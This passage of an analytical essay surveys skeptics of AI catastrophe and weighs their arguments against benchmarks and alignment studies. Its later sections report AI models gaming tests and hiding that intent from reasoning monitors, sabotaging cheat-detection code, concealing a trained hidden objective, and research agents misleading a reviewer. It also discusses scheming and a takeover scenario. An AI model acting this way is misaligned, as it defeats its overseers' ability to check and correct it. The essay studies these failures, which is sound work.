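Alexander replied to Pinker's letter that he needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and some later system to surpass humans. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that this will happen at today's level or just below human level.

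He also defends the idea of a general factor. If those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single underlying variable can statistically account for much of the difference between them. He writes that researchers have found this pattern in rats and primates, and something similar in birds and in comparisons between species. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index built on a similar idea.

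This is evidence against a picture of many unrelated mechanisms, in which a model's skill at translation would be a poor guide to its skill at programming. It is weaker evidence about the future. Developers tend to give each new model both more data and more computing power, so many abilities would rise together even if they had little else in common. And a factor that summarises existing models doesn't show how far the pattern extends beyond them.

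Alexander argues that words like "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but perfectly usable in extreme ones. He draws on *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which jokingly argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has no single measure. A snake is long but low, and a tall thin person is neither bigger nor smaller than a short fat one, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person.

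The parody refutes the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't show whether anyone will build an AI that exceeds people in every ability, as a cruise ship exceeds them in length, width, height and weight. Present AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Alexander accepts this unevenness and expects the weak abilities to pass the human level later, if progress continues.

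Carlsmith's argument doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale, because his APS systems need to excel at only some tasks. An AI that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion would be dangerous even if it lacked other skills, such as plumbing.

Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because greater general intelligence does not shorten a drug trial. How much this slows an AI system down depends on the field. A program can test code in seconds and check a formal proof entirely on a computer, but experiments in biology and manufacturing take longer. The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence would master the physical world overnight, but it gives little reason to think that no such system will arrive.

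According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which was relaying a report by The Decoder, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but says that careful safety engineering would do more against them than talk of doom.

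The exchange continued into November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). By then Pinker and Alexander agreed on a good deal. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) noted that both men think the technology is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. She wrote that they disagree about the nature of the machine, and asked what a machine "significantly smarter than humans," in Alexander's phrase, would be smarter at.

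### Language models as the wrong route

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He accepts that machines will one day surpass people, but doubts that large language models will do so. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

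One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still on course at the end is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every token is right is 37% for a hundred tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand, so long chains of reasoning would almost always fail.

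Another argument is about data. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. Much of what the child knows about how objects fall, slide and break has never been written down. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data. Such a system would predict what happens next in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

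Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been making a related case since the 1990s. In an early experiment, he trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would see the rule at once and copy odd numbers too, but the network kept ending them in 0. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise well near their training examples and badly outside them, and he attributes modern chatbots' confident falsehoods to the same weakness. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

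Neither man's argument depends on AI being harmless today. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a response to television coverage of Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026) dismissed extinction within five years as a fantasy but insisted that many risks from AI are real.

LeCun's formula is correct for errors that are independent and permanent. Many errors in modern systems are neither, because the systems can often notice a mistake, go back and try again. Even if all errors were independent and permanent, the formula would set no fixed limit on task length. Setting P to one half gives n ≈ 0.69/e, so a system with a tenth of the error rate can complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

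METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tracks something close to this by estimating how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a given model completes half the time. The figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). If the number of steps grows in line with the human time, the effective error rate per step fell by a factor of more than 270 in about three years. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a 50% success rate is far below what an airline or a hospital would want.

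The criticism also depends on what counts as a language model. Leading systems now work with images, run code, search the web and check their results with other software, and some of these abilities look like what Marcus said was missing. He can fairly claim that pure language models were not enough. But companies can add whatever else turns out to be necessary, including the world models that LeCun wants, so the criticism is only a limited reason to expect that superintelligence will stay out of reach.

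### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to design a better one, again and again. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that this is a very strong claim with weak support. A brief burst of progress would not be enough. Growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were far beyond the human level, and he sees several reasons to expect it to slow down well before then:

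- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Progress in any complex process soon depends on whichever part is slowest.
- Computing power needs chips, energy and money, and transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms.
- Large improvements in hardware or software may bring only small improvements in intelligence.

A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each doubling of their ability doubles the speed of that research, and each doubling takes k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before.

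| k | Each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% as long as the last | Growth accelerates |
| 2 | as long as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 150% as long as the last | Growth slows down |

Ideas can therefore get harder to find without preventing an explosion. Thorstad's best-known example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because density doubled about twenty times over the period they studied, each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. In the model, k would be 1.15 and growth would accelerate.

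The argument is weakest in assuming that doubling ability doubles research speed. Thorstad points to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where steady gains in performance have required exponential increases in computing power. If doubling density made research only 10% faster, the 15% increase in difficulty would outweigh this gain and progress would slow. Bottlenecks also limit how much research can speed up. If a tenth of the work consists of waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, research can never become more than ten times as fast, however capable the researchers are.

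Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to settle the matter. Thorstad shows that an intelligence explosion does not follow from machines' ability to design machines alone, but not that progress would stop before AI systems could threaten people. Carlsmith's argument works even if progress is gradual.

### What the skeptics predicted

The skeptics' record on capability is a fair test of how far to trust their judgement about the next few years.

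In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, language models could easily answer questions about situations like this.

In March 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. That year, he and Pinker took part in a long email exchange with Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether larger models would become much more capable. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One of the blunders was failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker, according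 to Alexander, guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 did not make them.

In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By METR's measure it has improved exponentially since then, with the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubling every few months.

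Marcus made more accurate predictions in early 2024. He said the year would bring several more models at the level of GPT-4, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to false answers. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, and false answers remain a problem.

An opponent who wanted to embarrass Pinker chose the quotations from him, and a handful of examples is not a proper sample. But each skeptic whose forecast failed had seen that the models of the time couldn't do a task and inferred a lasting limit of the method. The forecast that held up was about reliability and the pace of progress in a single year. This is a good reason to discount claims that language models will never do a particular thing, especially if the evidence is that they can't do it now.

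### Two benchmarks that were supposed to be hard

Researchers have also built tests to expose the gap between AI systems and people. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of them. The environments are new to the AI system, so they test something close to what Marcus says neural networks cannot do.

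FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult, research-level mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath.

| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, at release | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6, as ARC Prize revised the results in April |
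| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, with ARC Prize's standard software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, with context-management features designed by OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, at launch | about 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, corrected set of 43 problems |

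The ARC scores come from three publications by the ARC Prize Foundation: *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra has two scores because it was tested with different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score shows how much the same model gains from better management of what it has seen so far. The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), which also reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

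The problem sets differ, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% is not an exact measure of progress, but it is still a very large change in fourteen months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. Anyone who cited either test at its launch as evidence of a lasting barrier would have been wrong within a little over a year.

Both tests are also unusually favourable to AI. Each has definite answers, failure does no harm, and neither requires waiting for a physical experiment. ARC Prize says it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. In November 2026 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a much bolder claim, by a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, but nobody had verified the proof. The article also quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, as writing that "superintelligence is arriving". Wang is well placed to see what is coming,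 but his statement doesn't measure what AI can do.

### Evidence that the explosion has not begun

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). If he is right, the diminishing returns Thorstad describes are not yet having much effect.

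Other evidence from the same month supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found no self-sustaining research loop so far, in which AI systems improve their successors without depending on people. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, examined OpenAI's own data in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). On his reading, OpenAI's models have not improved on the company's real research tasks, though their scores on public tests have risen sharply.

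Epoch's index also shows little sign of an explosion, which should eventually make scores rise much faster. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, only slightly above the average of about 14 since September 2024. However, as with every such scale, a point near the top may represent more real ability than a point near the bottom. The index would also miss a change that began only in the summer.

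Studies of AI research show that AI systems do much of the labour but less of the thinking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

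Anthropic reported a much faster change, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside assessment would be stronger evidence. Even so, a rise of that size in six months is hard to reconcile with confidence that AI will never automate its own development.

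Forecasts of rapid takeoff have fared badly too. "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In one of its endings, they kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker remarked in November 2026 that the authors' most likely year was about six weeks away. That was their year for the arrival of superintelligence, and the passage he quotes puts the killing three years later. The authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027.

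Progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. That counts against anyone who treated 2027 as a deadline. But at that pace, an event predicted for 30 months after publication would happen after 45 months, only 15 months later.

### What a delay would change

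Skeptics about capability have their best case against the claim that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and soon. If they are right, and it arrives decades from now through a method nobody has invented yet, researchers would have more time to study how to control it and governments would have more time to act. That would lower the risk if people used the time well.

If LeCun is right about language models, some safety work could also become harder. Most tests and safety methods today are designed for language models, and if his world models replace them, researchers will have to find out which of those methods still work. LeCun thinks engineers can keep the new systems under control by building safe objectives into them, but that is a separate argument, and his criticism of language models doesn't support it.

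Carlsmith puts the chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 65%, and the risk at about 5%. Lowering the chance of feasibility to 30%, with his other premises unchanged, cuts the risk to 2.4%. To bring the risk down to 0.1% through doubts about arrival alone, a skeptic would have to put the chance of feasibility at about 1.3%, even though AI scores on some tests have risen from nearly zero to nearly perfect in months. That 0.1% would also cover only the years up to 2070, and arriving later would not in itself make superintelligence safer.

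## Skeptics who expect AI systems to do what they are built to do

Other skeptics grant that machines will become much more capable than people but expect no disaster. LeCun is also one of these skeptics, since he doubts only that language models will reach that level. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported his view that smarter-than-human systems will take their goals from people and collaborate with them. These skeptics can accept the first two of Carlsmith's six premises but reject the third, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. Their reasons differ and sometimes conflict.

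### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It is a means, like horns or sharp claws, and the goal has to come from somewhere else, which in animals was natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, cleverness also helped individuals rise in the group and leave more offspring, so people came to associate intelligence with ambition. AI systems, they argue, never went through natural selection and had no need to develop a survival instinct.

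LeCun and Zador cite other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence does not itself produce a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. If intelligence produced the desire to dominate, males and females of the same species would not differ so much.

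In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker also separates intelligence from motivation. He writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and argues that a circuit in the brain of one primate species tells us little about intelligence in general.

This is a good argument against a Terminator-style scenario but a weaker one for thinking AI is safe, because it amounts to half of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a bad one, including one nobody meant to give it.

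The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that a system can seek power as a means to other goals, without any lust for it. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes in his November essay, the AI kills the remaining humans because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its spreading factories and solar panels, a motive that doesn't require hatred.

Pinker, LeCun and Zador could still dispute that useful subgoals would lead an AI that far, as Gallow and Thorstad do. Arepo's *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) goes further, arguing that the concept may be too unclear to have made any real predictions. But this is a different argument from the one about evolution.

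Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between militaries already works as natural selection on AI and will make it selfish, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* Whether selection makes AI selfish depends on what buyers reward. Generations of breeding made dogs mostly friendly because people did not keep the ones that bit them. Customers would likewise drop an assistant that openly defied them, but they might well keep one that flattered them or made money by cutting corners they never saw.

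Language models did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people, who did, and that text is full of rivalry, ambition and fear of death. A model can reproduce these patterns without having the instincts behind them. The argument from evolution is therefore more reassuring about a planner built from scratch, the kind of system LeCun wants, than about the systems companies sell now.

### Guardrails inside the planner

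LeCun also wants engineers to build good goals in. He set out a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has since called the approach "objective-driven AI". A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the present state of its surroundings.
2. Its world model predicts what would follow from various sequences of actions.
3. A cost module scores each predicted outcome. The score is worse if the outcome is further from completing the task or breaks a guardrail.
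4. A planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, and the system carries it out.

In symbols, the planner picks the actions that minimise

T(s) + G₁(s) + G₂(s) + …,

where s is the predicted outcome, T measures how far it falls short of the task, and each G is the penalty for breaking one guardrail.

LeCun's design is supposed to be safe because every plan has to pass through the cost module before the system acts, and a user cannot talk the system out of guardrails that engineers have fixed in place. A chatbot's training makes harmful answers unlikely, but a cleverly worded request can sometimes still draw one out. Engineers could also inspect the list of guardrails in LeCun's design, whereas nobody can simply read a language model's goals from its billions of parameters.

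But the guardrails have to be right. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. To use it, an engineer would have to turn "harm" into something a computer can calculate from a predicted scene, in a way that allows surgery but forbids a stabbing. The engineer would probably train a neural network to recognise harm, and the network would make mistakes.

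Suppose a planner chooses the plan with the lowest score. Plan A scores 5 on the task and plan B scores 3, but plan B would injure somebody, so a harm detector should add a penalty of 100. If the detector misses the injury, the planner picks plan B. The same detector is less safe with a better planner, which compares more plans. Suppose the detector misses something serious in one plan out of 10,000. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a mistake. One that compares a million will encounter about a hundred, and it will choose one of them whenever that plan has the lowest score.

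LeCun could answer that engineers would find and correct such errors in testing, as they do with other machines. This is plausible for a robot that people can switch off, but harder to rely on if a system is so capable that nobody could correct it after its first serious error. The leading systems are still language models, so there is little evidence about how well engineers could find or correct errors in his design.

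### A machine that understands what people meant

In October 2019 Stuart Russell asked readers of the *New York Times* to imagine a superintelligent climate system. Its job is to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and it decides to do this by reducing the human population to zero. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in the same newspaper that month. She doubted that a machine could be that capable and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

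Mitchell gave a more general reason in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Human intelligence depends on emotions, desires, social life and a lot of everyday knowledge. She doubts that anyone could remove all this and give the "pure" intelligence that was left an arbitrary goal. On her view, a system could not become superintelligent without learning how people live and what matters to them, and what it learned would not remain separate from its goals.

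Pinker makes a similar argument about an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He writes that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

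Mitchell and Pinker have been right that capable AI systems would understand what people mean by their instructions. Leading language models easily understand why someone who wants a steady water level would object to drowning people nearby. An AI is less likely to ruin the world by taking an instruction too literally than it seemed when the main examples were game-playing programs.

Understanding people's values is different from having them. A con artist has to understand very well what victims want and whom they trust. Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation makes this problem worse for him, because if goals are extraneous to intelligence, a system could interpret an instruction perfectly and have no goal of following it. Mitchell avoids this difficulty by denying that intelligence and motivation are separate, but she then needs to explain why so many clever people understand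 what others care about without caring about it themselves.

Her argument is more convincing as a reason why alignment could be easier than people once thought. Developers can try to train a system to act on the understanding of human values it already has, instead of writing those values down line by line. The system may not even need to share them. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues against Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, a passenger needs a taxi driver to go to the right address and stop at red lights, even if the two have different outlooks on life. But the inputs that matter would include any real chance to escape human control, and developers can't safely test a system they are worried about by giving it one.

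### Belrose and Pope on what training does

Quintin Pope was even more optimistic in October 2023, when he was a doctoral student working on language models. In a debate published by Liron Shapira as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, he said that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He credited imitation of human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. He acknowledged that unknown facts about machine learning could still make the problem very hard.

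Pope and Nora Belrose think training shapes behaviour directly. After each batch of examples, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network so that its output moves closer to the desired one. Over many examples, these adjustments give the network dispositions that resemble what the examples show. They think a comparison with evolution adds little, because developers can observe what training does. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's evolution analogy is not a theory that data could refute.

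Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack one particular reason for expecting hidden goals. It concerns scheming, which means that an AI behaves well to deceive its developers while planning to gain power later. Carlsmith had discussed the reason in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023):

1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals.
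2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it with nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of argument leads to a false conclusion about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. The number of ways to assign an answer to every possible problem is a 1 followed by about 430 million zeros. Of the assignments that get all 992 training problems right, the share that also gets at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. By this reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else, but it learned to solve problems it had not seen.

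Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded image classifiers for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but hardly better than chance on other data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but arrived at one that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Training therefore does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples, and counting those networks is a poor way to predict the result.

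Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a "goal" that drives the rest of it. They think it learns many context-dependent habits, which people then summarise as a goal. Even an explicit internal objective might not produce a schemer. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, estimates the risk of a malpractice suit for each, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. If it searches through enough plans, it will choose a silly one that scores well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

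The hospital example shows a problem with LeCun's guardrails. The system searches hard for actions that do well on an imperfect safety score, and it finds one that the score wrongly rates as safe. Belrose and Pope have a point that such a mistake need not involve scheming, but a patient waiting for the operation could still be harmed by it.

They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Several replies suggest that this is overconfident.

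In the comments on the essay, some defenders of the counting argument said that simple possibilities should get more weight than complex ones, and that a suitably weighted count does predict that networks can learn to add. They believe it also predicts that most of the likely goals differ from the ones people want. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states explicitly that the argument applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The real disagreement is about whether training supplies such a reason, which counting possible goals can't settle.

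The coin-collecting agent described in the introduction gives the optimists some support. One commenter pointed out that placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training episodes stopped the agent from heading for the old spot. The network learned to go for the coin, even though it could have learned some bizarre rule that also fitted the altered episodes. Another commenter replied that an agent able to plan around its training would be a different case. Whatever its goal, its best move would be to fetch the coin while someone was checking, so more varied examples might not distinguish a good goal from a bad one.

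Refuting an argument for scheming also removes only one reason to expect it. To justify a probability of 0.1%, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence against scheming. They briefly argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This is a fair reason to lower the probability, but hardly enough to lower it that far.

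Unintended power-seeking doesn't always require scheming. To lower Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to 0.1% through his third premise alone, a skeptic would have to cut the probability of that premise from 40% to about 0.8%. That would mean being nearly certain that safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones, even when the developers' own measures of good behaviour are faulty.

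### A coding assistant that wants to pass

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and gives it one point whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The assistant can write correct programs for 950 tasks. The other 50 are too hard, but it could pass the tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. The company later adds a reviewer, who would catch 40 of those 50 cheats. For each one caught, the assistant loses the point for passing and one more as a penalty.

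| What the assistant does | Points with tests only | Points with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes honest code every time | 950 | 950 |
| Cheats on all 50 hard tasks | 1,000 | 920 |
| Cheats only on the 10 that the reviewer would miss | 960 | 960 |

Belrose and Pope would point to the 950 tasks that reward real programming. They make up nearly all the training, so the assistant should acquire a strong habit of programming properly. Training also reinforces only what the assistant tries, so if it never tries to cheat, the extra 50 points have no effect. If it does try, the company can look at the programs, repair the tests and train it again.

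Someone more worried would point to the 50 hard tasks. On the easy tasks, writing good code and satisfying the checker get exactly the same reward, so the assistant cannot learn from them which one the company had in mind. On the hard tasks, satisfying the checker gets more reward. Adding the reviewer removes the advantage of blatant cheating, but selective cheating still gets the most reward. The assistant would generalise very well in this case, but it would have learned to satisfy the checker rather than to write good code.

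Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed something close to this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned to make a program quit before the tests had run, or to make the software skip them. It often wrote the plan openly in its reasoning, so a weaker model that read the reasoning could catch the cheating. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

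This is also a problem for the argument that a clever enough system would grasp what people meant. The model's reasoning showed that it could tell a proper solution from a trick, but it had no reason to prefer the proper solution when the trick earned more reward.

### Experiments on what models learn beyond the lesson

Bad behavior learned in one task, such as cheating on tests, may spread to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. So a model with no evolutionary history can produce talk of domination after training on examples that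 contained none.

In the same experiment, the broad effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model appeared to learn something different from its context. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. These results support Belrose and Pope's claim that training shapes dispositions and can reshape them. They fit less well with the idea that a network learns only a loose collection of habits, because narrow training changed the model's behaviour on many unrelated questions.

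Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a method closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its behaviour worsened in other areas. When they asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

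The researchers then applied standard training with human feedback, the method Pope had been so confident in. The model behaved well in chat-style conversations but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. The feedback had changed its behaviour mainly in situations like those the graders saw.

Another remedy worked much better. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that models learn something like "I am the kind of system that breaks the rules", and that developers can prevent this by changing the rules. It is encouraging that such a simple change helped so much, but few people would have guessed in advance that it would.

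Developers may also be able to find a bad goal after training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without being told its goal. Three found it, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. The researchers had planted only one goal, in a model far short of superintelligence, but the result counts against the assumption that a hidden goal would be undetectable.

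### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The strongest recent evidence for the optimists is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which studied whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and exploiting a faulty measure of success, and used a small open model of two to seven billion parameters for each.

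Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and got a score. It could see what the other agents had tried. The score for each test was

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which makes it hard to compensate for failing one test by excelling at others. Scores of 90%, 90% and 1% have an ordinary average of about 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%.

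For all ten failures, the agents' best method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all of a set of open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not generalise, as the example of the coding assistant would lead us to expect. These results suggest that using varied tests is a practical way to teach a model the intended behaviour.

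The agents also did well against people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so it is affordable to run many attempts.

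Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's combined alignment score to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 by Epoch's index, so this is a small example of a weaker system improving the behaviour of a stronger one. The optimists' argument depends on this continuing to work as the systems improve.

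A monitor and a follow-up review confirmed that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten it wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan (a few attempts did more than one of these). One agent planned to include a banned kind of example and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

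Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through long training on other tasks. They note that an agent has nothing to work towards if nobody has built a test for a new or rare failure. Some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where developers get feedback more easily.

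## Skeptics who expect institutions to keep AI in check

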